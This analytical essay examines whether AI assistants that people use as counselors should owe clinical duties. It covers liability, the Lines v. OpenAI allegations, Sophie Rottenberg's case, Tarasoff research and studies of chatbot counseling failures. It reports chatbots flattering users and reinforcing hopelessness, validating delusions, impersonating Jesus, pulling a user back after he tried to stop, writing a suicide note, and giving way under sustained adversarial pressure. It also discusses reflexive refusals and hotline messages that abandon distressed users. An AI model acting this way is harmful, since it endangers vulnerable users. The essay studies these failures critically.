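In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against low-risk products that make only wellness claims, such as helping people relax or manage stress. Under this approach, a general-purpose assistant stays well outside device law, even if thousands of people use it every night for depression.

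### One set of facts under each route

Suppose the man who talks to his assistant at midnight keeps doing so for two more months. The assistant never claims to be a therapist. When he writes that nothing will get better, it answers that his hopelessness makes sense, and when he writes that his sister must be tired of him, it says he knows her best. He never mentions suicide, but one night he tries to kill himself and survives with a permanent injury. Before release, the company had found in testing that the model agreed with users too readily in long conversations.

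The last detail is realistic, because OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025 and later acknowledged that the update had flattered users and reinforced negative emotions. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states suing OpenAI cite this tendency and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. The coordinated suits include a similar allegation about a boy in Lebanon. According to Focal News, his family says that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and wrote dark statements designed to keep him engaged.

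| Route | What the result would depend on | Likely result for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Whether the tendency to agree belongs to the product's design or to the content of its replies | His best claim, if he can prove the replies contributed to the attempt |
| Failure to warn | Whether a specific warning would have changed what he or his sister did | Possible, but hard to prove |
| Ordinary negligence | Whether the assistant added to the danger or only failed to reduce it | Good prospects in Florida, less certain in California |
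| Negligent undertaking | Whether he relied on a safety feature that the company ran badly | Weak, since no feature promised to act on hopelessness alone |
| Information fiduciary | Whether the company exploited his despair to keep him talking | No claim without new legislation |
| Medical device law | Whether the company intended the assistant to treat a disease | Probably no violation, and no right to sue |

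The man's best claim is the design claim, because the company chose how to train the model and had evidence of the problem. The company would argue that "your hopelessness makes sense" is an expression, and that under *Garcia* expressions aren't products. The man's lawyers would answer that they object to a pattern across thousands of replies, which the company measured and could have changed. Causation would be harder to prove, because the man was already depressed and a jury would need expert evidence that two months of the model agreeing with him made a difference.

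A licensed counselor would have had to ask him directly about suicide, probably in the first week. None of these routes clearly requires an assistant to do that. The risk-benefit test comes closest, because his lawyers could propose a design in which the assistant asks about suicide after repeated signs of hopelessness, and call clinicians to testify that this design would have been safer. The company would then have to explain why it had left the question out.

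## What would the assistant have to do differently?

One of the simplest changes would be for the assistant to ask directly about suicide. When the man at midnight writes that he cannot see the point of getting up tomorrow, it could ask whether he is having thoughts of killing himself. If he says no, it could ask who else knows how bad the past ten nights have been, and suggest that he tell his sister or see a doctor this week. If he says yes, it would have to ask whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, and then try to bring in another person.

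A counselor's other duties also translate into behavior that someone could look for in a transcript.

| What a counselor does | What an assistant could do | What an assistant cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and past attempts, and asks again as things change | Ask the same questions when a user sounds hopeless, and repeat them on later nights | Hear from relatives, or know that a user is hiding a plan |
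| Writes a safety plan with the client, listing warning signs, ways to cope and people to call | Draft the plan with the user, save it and bring it up when the warning signs return | Make sure that the people on the list will answer |
| Works out how to put guns or pills out of reach, often with a relative's help | Suggest that someone else keep them for now, and refuse to discuss methods | Remove anything, or check that somebody did |
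| Takes a deluded client's fear seriously without agreeing with the belief, and arranges an assessment | State plainly that nothing supports the belief, stop any role-play that feeds it and urge the user to call a doctor | Examine the user, or check whether an unlikely story is true |
| Admits when a problem is beyond their training, and refers the client | Name the kind of professional the user needs and help write the first message | Recognize every case that it handles badly |
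| Stays with a client in danger until someone else takes over | Keep talking while the user calls a crisis line, and alert a contact the user chose earlier | Go to the user, or be sure that help has arrived |
| Follows up soon after a crisis | Ask about the crisis when the user next writes, and return to the safety plan | Find out what happened to a user who never comes back |
| Keeps the relationship professional and works toward the client needing less help | Encourage contact with other people, suggest breaks and avoid claiming to be a friend | Stop the user from opening another chatbot |
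| Explains at the start what stays private and what does not | Tell the user who can read the chats and when staff might contact someone | Offer the legal privilege that protects talks with a therapist |

Current models can write nearly everything in the middle column. Most of the last column needs a second source of information, or a person who can go to the user's home. A counselor worried about a client can call the client's wife or ask a colleague for a second opinion. A company that took on these duties would therefore need trained staff and links to crisis services as well as better replies.

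Some of the duties also conflict. If an assistant recommends a professional every time a user mentions despair, it acknowledges its limits but may leave the user with nobody to talk to that night. Warmth that keeps a suicidal person talking may also make that person more dependent on the assistant.

### What practitioners found when models acted as counselors

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had practitioners look for ethical violations by models instructed to act as counselors. Seven peer counselors trained in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, wrote and revised those instructions. They tested the instructions in 110 sessions, playing the client, and discussed the results at 60 group meetings over 18 months. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated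 sessions, which the researchers made by taking public transcripts of human peer counseling and having a model write the counselor's replies.

The team identified 15 kinds of violation and grouped them under five themes: ignoring the client's circumstances, working poorly with the client, deceptive empathy, discrimination and poor crisis management. In one simulated session, a client said that her father seemed to wish she had never been born. The model responded as if this were a fact she had to bear. All three psychologists thought the response had made things worse by reinforcing her belief. A CBT therapist would normally have helped her question the belief.

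In another session, a client wrote about being lonely and depressed. The model apologized, said it could not provide the help the client needed, and recommended a mental health professional or a trusted person, but it gave no crisis line number. One psychologist called this abandonment of someone already distressed about rejection. The psychologist wanted the model to give the 988 number and explain its limits with compassion.

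That advice is hard to combine with the study's criticism of empathy. The practitioners objected to phrases such as "I understand" and "Oh, dear friend. I see you," because a model has no experience of its own to draw on. A workable rule might allow kind remarks about the user's situation, such as "That sounds exhausting," but forbid claims about the chatbot's feelings or friendship, such as "I will always be here for you."

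The study is good evidence of what kinds of failure to look for, but not of how common they are. The models it tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024 or earlier. The simulated sessions reused messages that clients had originally written to a human, so the clients could not react to what the model wrote.

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against Chinese professional standards, using 1,058 scenarios in which a user asks for something a counselor should refuse or handle carefully. A second AI model played the user and kept pressing for up to 15 turns, for example by pleading, getting angry or saying the chatbot was the only one the user trusted. GPT-5.5, the newest of the nine models, broke a standard in 7 percent of its first replies and in 31 percent of full conversations. ChatCounselor, a model specialized for mental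 health, broke one in 94 percent of full conversations.

Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the researchers searched for the kind of pressure most likely to work. The AI model that played the user also judged the replies. Even so, GPT-5.5's result suggests that a good first answer isn't enough to meet a counselor's duties. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a model at first helps a user think about a relationship without deciding for them, but after more pressure tells them to end it.

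### How could a system tell that it has become someone's counselor?

Some duties apply from an assistant's first conversation with anyone, such as being honest about who reads the chats and not endorsing a delusion. Crisis duties can start with a single message. Only the duties of a continuing relationship, such as following up and limiting dependence, require a company to work out whether its assistant has become someone's counselor.

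| Signal | Example | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarming message | A user writes that he plans to die | Misses hints, and flags song lyrics and fiction | Software reads every message but can discard those it does not flag |
| Repeated disclosure | A user describes despair on six nights in two weeks | Cannot easily separate a diary habit from worsening depression | The company keeps a dated record of the user's distress |
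| Reliance | A user writes that nobody else knows | Works only if the user mentions it | The record also covers relatives and friends who never agreed to it |
| Tailored advice | The assistant adjusts a plan for sleep and exercise every week | Training for a marathon looks similar | The company keeps symptoms, medication and advice, much like a medical file |

A detector that looks for single alarming messages would probably miss the man at midnight, because he never mentions suicide. Suppose the company instead looked for users who express distress on at least five days out of fourteen and say they have no other help. He would meet that test on the fifth night if he had already written that he talks to nobody else. The assistant could then start asking about risk and steering him toward other people. Someone who complained about work once a week would notice no change.

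Dependence of this kind does not seem rare among people in treatment. In an April 2026 survey of American psychologists, reported by the medical news and reference service epocrates, 36 percent of those describing patients who used chatbots said that patients had become dependent on one. Only 6.3 percent of invited psychologists completed the survey, and those with worrying cases may have been more likely to answer.

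To look for patterns in a user's conversations, the company has to store information about them. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users do not feel they are in a continuous relationship. It also calls for a legal right to "mental privacy," which would protect data that AI can use to infer someone's state of mind without their conscious disclosure. A system that counts a user's bad nights produces that kind of data. But the advisory also recommends that chatbots detect harmful conversations, and a chatbot that keeps no memory from one day to the next can't detect that a user has been getting worse for a month.

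A company could reduce the conflict by storing the safety record separately from the memory that makes the assistant seem familiar. The record might hold only dates and a category such as "hopelessness," expire after 30 days, and be off limits for advertising or training. Users would still have to trust the company, and a list of dates when someone felt hopeless is sensitive even if it leaves out what they said.

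After several difficult conversations, the assistant could also tell the user that this has come up a lot lately and ask whether anyone else is helping. A counselor would ask the same question, and the user would choose what to disclose. Asking works badly with people who hide things, and the assistant would still need enough memory to know that there were several conversations. But for a general-purpose assistant, asking seems a better first step than silently building a psychological profile of every user.

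As with threats to other people, if the company's legal duty depended entirely on what it had noticed, the company would have a reason to notice less.

### What the law and professional advice already require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

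From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, using "evidence-based methods" that the law doesn't define. People injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The law exempts productivity and customer service tools only if people use them for nothing else, so it may well cover a general-purpose assistant with a memory. The law would still do little for the man at midnight, because he has not expressed suicidal thoughts and it doesn't require the chatbot to ask about them. A rule against producing "suicide" content is more sensibly read as covering content that encourages or assists suicide, since a referral to a suicide hotline also has to mention the subject.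 Read very literally, though, the rule could even discourage the chatbot from asking.

Some child-safety groups thought the final law was too weak. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support shortly before it passed. Governor Newsom signed it and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. But the law he signed leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that displays the hotline number can still face a negligence claim over the rest of the conversation.

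The American Psychological Association's advisory covers much more of the table, although it is not binding. It recommends that developers tell users clearly and repeatedly that they are talking to AI, add prompts to take breaks, and make chatbots less human-like. Chatbots should not validate delusions or discourage users from talking to real people. When a chatbot detects a crisis, it should immediately give contact details for services staffed by people, and developers should test that process rigorously.

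The advisory's first recommendation is that people should not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, though they might use them alongside a therapist. The advisory doesn't describe how to be a good AI counselor, but a court could still treat its safeguards as evidence of what a careful company would do.

The American Psychological Association has since published a guide for users and summarized it in a news release. It suggests asking the AI to challenge your thinking and limiting use that interferes with sleep or social life. That is reasonable advice for most people, but someone in a manic episode would have trouble following it, so the company can't leave those precautions entirely to users.

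### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has built the nearest thing to a counselor's handoff, an optional ChatGPT feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver for the company to alert in a crisis (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The feature, announced in May, extended to adults a system that already sent alerts about teenagers with linked accounts. A user can name one adult, who has a week to accept (Tarre, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*, 2026).

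When software flags a conversation, trained staff review it and decide whether the danger is acute. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. If staff judge the danger acute, the user's trusted contact gets a general notice that the user discussed self-harm in a worrying way, with encouragement to reach out. The notice includes no chat content, and the user can remove the contact at any time.

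These limits protect privacy and make the feature acceptable to people who would never agree to automatic calls to the police. They also mean that the contact may not know how urgent the situation is, and an hour may be too long to wait if someone has already taken an overdose. The people with the greatest need may never sign up. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT but hid her suicidal thoughts from the people closest to her, so she might well not have nominated anyone.

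Anthropic said in December 2025 that a small model scans conversations in its Claude app for signs of suicide or self-harm and adds a banner pointing to human support. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude can provide emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit instructions for suicide and self-harm. That rule covers part of the duty on lethal means, but a chatbot could follow it without ever asking a hopeless user about risk.

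None of these companies can promise a therapist's confidentiality, and the honest course is to tell users so before they confide. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, notes that chatbots on Meta's platform and on Character.AI instead promised confidentiality and even alluded to federal health privacy law. A company with an alert feature has an extra reason to be clear, because its own staff may read the conversations that users most want to keep private.

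### *Lines v. OpenAI*, stage by stage

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over conversations with its GPT-4o model that preceded his suicide attempt. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). These are all allegations, and his lawyers chose which messages to quote.

Lines learned in 2024 that he had bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. By that fall, he had allegedly told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication and was asking it for advice on his health and relationships. The app's memory feature was on by default. A counselor would have asked about past episodes and treatment, and agreed with him on what to do if signs of mania appeared. An assistant could have asked whether he had a psychiatrist and offered to save a short plan. Mentioning a diagnosis is not an emergency and would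 not have justified alerting anyone.

On March 1, 2025, Lines allegedly wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" and felt completely lost and alone. He added that he was worried he was "just in a crazy delusion." ChatGPT allegedly replied that he was describing a spiritual awakening, possibly a divine calling, and that doubt was part of the journey.

A counselor's duty is clearest at this stage, because Lines himself had raised the possibility that he was deluded. A counselor would have used his doubt to ask about his sleep, medication and safety, and would have tried to arrange an assessment that day. Without diagnosing anything, the assistant could have reminded him of the diagnosis he had disclosed and told him that his worry was a good reason to call his psychiatrist immediately. This duty wouldn't require an assistant to treat religious belief as illness. Many people ask sincere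 questions about scripture, but few of them have a bipolar diagnosis, believe they are Christ and fear that they are deluded.

Over the next three weeks, Lines allegedly spent hours at a time with ChatGPT, lost sleep and withdrew from friends and family. He called it his "bestie" and "sister," and it described their bond as "something rare, something real." On March 17 he told it about a manic episode on a February flight, which had ended with the plane diverting to Denver. It allegedly called the incident "a sign, a summons." It also began to speak as Jesus and promised to appear to him in person. When Lines objected that this was "GPT manipulation," it allegedly tried to prove that it was real.

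By then the assistant had both kinds of signal. After the single message about manipulation, it should have ended the role-play and told him plainly that he was talking to software. Given the pattern over three weeks, it should also have set limits on his dependence and asked who else knew what was happening. The flight was strong evidence of a recent episode, so the assistant should have asked whether his doctors knew about it and urged him to contact them again.

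In late March Lines allegedly wrote several times about wanting to "come home" to God, and ChatGPT went along with it. Software that searches for explicit talk of suicide could easily miss that phrase, but given the previous weeks, a counselor would have immediately asked whether he meant dying. On March 28 he wrote that he needed help. Later, shortly before losing consciousness, he wrote that he "took enough." ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was in control of the next step.

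At that point the handoff takes priority over the other duties. The assistant should have told him to call 911 immediately, asked whether anyone was nearby and kept repeating the instruction. Meanwhile, the company should have alerted a person who could act. OpenAI had no Trusted Contact feature for adults at the time. An emergency team found him several hours later, after someone requested a wellness check, and he spent nearly two weeks in the hospital.

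Lines wrote to ChatGPT again from the hospital on April 3, and it allegedly asked if he wanted to "go dark for real this time." A counselor's duty of continuity would have required asking whether he was safe, encouraging him to show the conversations to his doctors, and helping him follow their plan. When he tried to stop using ChatGPT two days later, it allegedly sent long messages that drew him back. A counselor trying to limit his dependence would have supported his decision to stop and checked that he had other help.

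As one remedy, Lines is asking the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up, which would fit badly with these duties. It would have stopped the role-play, but it could also cut off someone who has just taken an overdose. The practitioners in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues criticized models for withdrawing in this way. A better order would require ChatGPT to drop the role-play and every other topic but keep the conversation open for getting help.

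OpenAI can argue that Lines was already ill, since the episode on the plane came before the March conversations. His lawyers reply that he had never had such an intense episode or been suicidal before. They also point to October 30, 2025, when he again asked to speak with God. GPT-4o allegedly answered that it could stay with him emotionally but could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being." If that account is accurate, OpenAI was able to make the same model refuse the role seven months after the attempt. Lines would still have to show that the company could reasonably have done so by March.

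## Would clinical duties help or harm the people who use assistants this way?

A legal duty can change a company's behavior in ways that legislators and judges don't intend. A company that has to protect suicidal users might hire people who can take over in a crisis and train its assistant to ask better questions. Or it might decide that the safest assistant is one that won't discuss suicide at all. No study appears to have compared assistants with a clinician's duties to assistants without them. The best available evidence concerns chatbots without such duties and therapists who have them.

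### What users could lose

Many people who confide in an assistant have no therapist. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of SB 903, a bill on AI and psychotherapy, cites research in which nearly half of American adults with mental health needs reported barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and scarce services. Others avoid care they could get. Miers and Yeh point out in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that treatment can put a pilot's certification at risk, and that fear of the police keeps some people from calling the 988 crisis line.

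People who use chatbots for support mostly say it helps. Miers and Yeh cite a study of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13 percent had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 percent of those found the advice helpful. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide.

These surveys show that users value the help, but not that they get better. A study of current Replika users leaves out people who gave up on the app and people who have died. Users may also call a chatbot helpful because it agrees with them. Even so, when 30 people credit a product with keeping them alive, legislators should be careful about making such products refuse more conversations.

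### What the trials found

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College team built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

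Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group at both four and eight weeks. The gap between the groups was 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety, and 0.6 to 0.8 for eating disorders. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list probably makes it look better than it is, because people on a waiting list get no attention and know they aren't being treated. The trial can't show whether Therabot would have done better than a self-help book, a human therapist or ChatGPT. The researchers also excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and clinical duties matter most for those people.

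Therabot had safeguards that general-purpose assistants lack. The team trained it on conversations they wrote to show evidence-based replies. Newsday reports that a human monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful or had no evidence behind it. Staff stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot. Opponents of AI therapy bans often cite the trial, but it supports the case for clinical duties at least as well, because Therabot operated under something close to them.

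Results for other therapy chatbots are more modest. The Assembly committee describes a two-week trial with 70 college students in which Woebot, the scripted chatbot, reduced depression. It also says that preliminary studies found therapy chatbots about half as effective as conventional cognitive behavioral therapy. Spytska (2025) randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders living in war zones to either a chatbot or three sessions a week with a therapist. Anxiety fell by about a third with the chatbot and by nearly half with the therapist. With results like these, a chatbot is worth having for someone who can't get therapy, but it is a bad replacement for therapy someone already has.

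A ban can push people from a specialized product to a general one. After Illinois restricted AI therapy, the app Ash blocked users there and showed them a message saying the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm." Ash's maker has an interest in saying so, but Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist whose lab leads the Therabot research, also complained that Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove that an app was safe and effective. Unlike a ban, a duty of care would let a careful therapy app stay on the market.

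### The failures that duties are meant to prevent

The best-known evidence of harm comes from older models. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person described. The models showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression.

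The researchers then sent messages from imaginary users with suicidal thoughts, delusions and other serious symptoms. Human therapists responded appropriately 93 percent of the time, while general-purpose models such as GPT-4o failed in about one reply in five. Commercial therapy chatbots did worse. One of them gave a plain factual answer to a question that should have raised concern about suicide because the user had just lost a job.

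Companies have since replaced those models. NPR reported in August 2026 that most companies had tightened their safeguards over the past year, so their chatbots no longer encourage suicide or suggest methods. Long conversations are still a problem, though. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 broke professional standards far more often under repeated pressure than in its first replies. A duty that covered only the reply to an alarming message would miss most of those failures.

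The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialized less with other people. But the researchers assigned only the chatbot's style and the conversation topics. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

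The survey in which psychologists described patients' dependence on chatbots has the same weakness, because it can't separate the effects of the chatbot from those of the patient's illness. The evidence for a duty to limit dependence is therefore weaker than the evidence for a duty to ask about suicide. The case for limiting dependence relies partly on companies' incentives. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that the business model for general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged as long as possible.

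### Hotline messages and refusals

Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, argue that liability would make assistants worse at helping distressed people. No company can prevent every suicide. If a company can be liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, they argue, it will protect itself by having its assistant give the 988 number even when the user hasn't mentioned suicide, or end the conversation.

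Miers and Yeh think hotline referrals can deepen shame and stop people from talking, especially people who already know about the hotline and want something else. Suicide prevention training such as Question, Persuade, Refer teaches volunteers to build trust before they suggest help. Miers and Yeh also expect companies to spend less on detecting suicidal users if detection creates legal risk. They suggest that legislators consider a liability shield similar to the one Section 230 gives websites.

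A negligence claim requires a breach, and a death doesn't prove one, so liability is less automatic than they suggest. If a court applied a clinical standard to an assistant, it could even count a reflexive hotline message or a refusal against the company. A psychologist in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues similarly called one refusal abandonment.

Companies must consider the cost of a trial as well as the verdict, though. A lawyer can easily count hotline messages for a jury, but proving that a long conversation was well judged is much harder. OpenAI has already used such a count in its defense in the Raine case. So Miers and Yeh are probably right about the incentive, at least when the duty is vague. A broad shield would remove that incentive, but unless legislators made an exception, it would also protect a company whose chatbot encouraged someone to die.

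### What happened when therapists had to warn

Justice Clark predicted in *Tarasoff* that a duty to protect victims would increase violence by driving patients away from treatment. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tests this prediction by comparing homicide rates in states that adopted the duty at different times.

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, a dissertation containing an earlier version of the study, explains the method. It uses state homicide rates from 1981 to 2003 and fits an equation that in simplified form is:

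ln(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × optional duty + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend and controlled for factors such as unemployment, police spending and cocaine. α was about 0.05, so homicides were about 5 percent higher under a mandatory duty, or a little over four extra deaths per million people. Laws that allowed but did not require therapists to warn had no significant effect.

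Some of Edwards's checks support the result. The increase was larger when killings by strangers were left out, as the theory predicts, because patients usually threaten people they know. The laws also explained almost none of the variation in manslaughter, theft or robbery, so a general rise in crime is a less likely explanation.

But the size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 percent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase all homicides by 5 percent. Edwards replies that the laws also deter some people from starting treatment, which would make the relevant group larger. That is possible, but the study has no data on who entered or left therapy.

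Another problem is that many states adopted the duty in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was also driving up homicides, and Edwards had to combine two imperfect measures of cocaine use to account for this. Economists have since shown that this type of comparison can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. California, where *Tarasoff* was decided, has had the duty since 1976, before the data begin, so the basic estimate does not directly measure the duty's effect there.

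Edwards's estimate also fell from 9 percent in an early draft to 5 percent later. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post about the early draft, concluded that giving such warnings was medical malpractice. Edwards's work is a good reason to take Clark's prediction seriously, but multiplying 5 percent by the number of chatbot users would not give a sound estimate of harm.

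Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found that teenage suicides were about 9 percent higher in states with duty-to-warn laws, but found no such effect among adults. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, compared states' rules on suing doctors over a patient's suicide. Suicides were 9.3 percent higher where psychiatrists could be liable but other doctors could not. They were 10.7 percent lower where other doctors could be liable.

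Dillbary and colleagues attribute the difference to whether doctors can avoid risky patients. A psychiatrist who fears a lawsuit can decline to treat someone at high risk of suicide, while other doctors generally can't and so provide better care. An AI company is in between because it can't easily turn away suicidal people when they sign up, but its assistant can refuse to talk once they mention suicide. If the law treated an abrupt refusal as a breach of duty, the company would have more reason to improve the care. Edwards worked on all of these studies and they use similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect every result.

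### Whether therapists and patients changed

Surveys offer some evidence that therapists avoid risky patients. Rosenhan and colleagues' *Ripple Effects of Tarasoff* (1993) reports on a questionnaire mailed in 1987 and returned by 872 California psychiatrists, psychologists and others. About 46 percent said they avoided counseling potentially dangerous people. Roughly two-fifths of those, or a little under a fifth of all respondents, gave fear of *Tarasoff* liability as at least part of the reason. Therapists also avoided these patients because the work was difficult and they feared for their own safety, so removing the duty would not have ended all of the avoidance.

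The duty changed what happened in therapy too. Thirty-seven percent of the therapists said they discussed dangerousness more often because of *Tarasoff*, and 32 percent paid more attention to less serious threats. According to Edwards's dissertation, 60 percent thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted courts to overturn a rule that exposed them to lawsuits. Therapists are also badly placed to know what their patients are holding back.

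Warnings to intended victims seem to have done less damage than critics feared. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* reports interviews with 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued a warning. They said that in most cases the warning had little effect on their relationship with the patient or improved it. Almost three-quarters of the intended victims they reached already knew about the threat. But most of these patients were in hospitals or emergency rooms, where they might expect staff to intervene, while someone typing to an assistant at home may expect complete privacy.

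Therapists also feared liability more than their record in court justified. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* examined 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006 and found only six verdicts for the people suing. A company might likewise become too cautious for fear of lawsuits it would probably win.

### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Both sides of this debate cite the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT while hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described it in the New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Rottenberg had used a popular prompt to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. In early November 2024 she told it that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, and the chatbot's reply urged her to reach out to someone immediately. She also wrote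 that she had told nobody else about her suicidal thoughts and didn't plan to.

In December Rottenberg told her parents that she was suicidal, but she described the crisis as temporary and said they didn't have to worry. She died in early February 2025. Her family found the conversations that July.

These facts strongly support a duty to alert someone. About three months before she died, Rottenberg had stated a plan and a date. Her parents were living with her, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression, so an alert would have reached people able and willing to help. Reiley asks whether Harry should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened.

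But Reiley suspects that her daughter hid the worst from her therapist because she feared being sent to a hospital. Talking to a chatbot, she writes, "had fewer consequences." If Harry had reported users as a therapist might, Rottenberg might not have confided in it either. Opponents of mandatory alerts expect many other users to hold back in the same way.

The harm from that silence would depend on how much the conversation was helping the user. Rottenberg's messages reached nobody who could act on them until after her death, so being able to confide in Harry did little to protect her life. But losing the conversation could do a lot of harm to someone who gets through a bad night by talking and sees a doctor the next week. An alert also might not have saved Rottenberg, since her parents learned in December that she was suicidal and still couldn't see how serious it was.

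Two experts who spoke to NPR suggested help that wouldn't require telling anyone about Rottenberg's suicidal thoughts without her consent. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, said she would have discussed those thoughts first, asking when they came and what had happened just before. She also thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention specialist at Johns Hopkins, would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation.

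Harry instead offered a six-step plan with many bullet points, which Reiley thinks her daughter found easy to ignore. NPR reports that Harry twice refused to write a suicide note, then wrote one when the daughter asked a third time. A duty could require a company to fix both failures without making users afraid that the assistant would report them.

### Which effects depend on the drafting

Several of the likely harms come from particular rules and would be smaller under different ones.

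| Choice in the rule | Version more likely to cause harm | Version less likely to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| When the company is liable | Whenever someone links a death to a conversation | Only when the company fell below a stated standard of care |
| Ending the conversation | The company faces no penalty for refusing to talk | Abruptly leaving a suicidal user counts as a breach |
| When to tell someone else | The user seems "likely" to do harm | The user has described a serious plan, and a trained person has read it |
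| Whom to tell | The police, in every case | A contact the user chose, with emergency services for immediate danger |
| What users know | A clause in the terms of use mentions alerts | The assistant explains the policy early and tells the user before an alert if it is safe |

New York's experience shows why the threshold for reporting matters. After a mass shooting, the state required mental health providers to report people who were "likely" to engage in harm, and about 75,000 people ended up in a database, according to MDedge. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could produce far more reports under the same threshold.

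If a company may alert someone about a user without the user's consent, some people will stop confiding in its assistant, however high the threshold for an alert is. Duties that only improve the conversation, such as asking about suicide or helping the user write to a therapist, are much less likely to discourage people from confiding, so the case for them is stronger than the case for mandatory alerts.

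Edwards's results suggest a compromise, since homicides did not rise significantly where therapists could choose whether to warn. But the study of 70 appeals found that laws requiring a warning seemed to protect clinicians best, and laws permitting one may have left them more exposed to lawsuits. Legislators who gave AI companies the same choice would also have to protect reasonable decisions not to send an alert. Otherwise, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to report every doubtful case.

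## How could anyone check that the duties are met?

If a company promises that its assistant will ask about suicide, stay with a user in danger and bring in a human, outsiders have little way of checking whether it does, because the conversations are private and the company keeps the logs. Most public evidence therefore comes from tests with invented users, which are cheap and easy to repeat but leave out much of what makes counseling hard. Evidence from real users is better but much harder to get.

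### Fixed questions

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude both gave direct answers when asked which methods were most likely to be fatal, according to a later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

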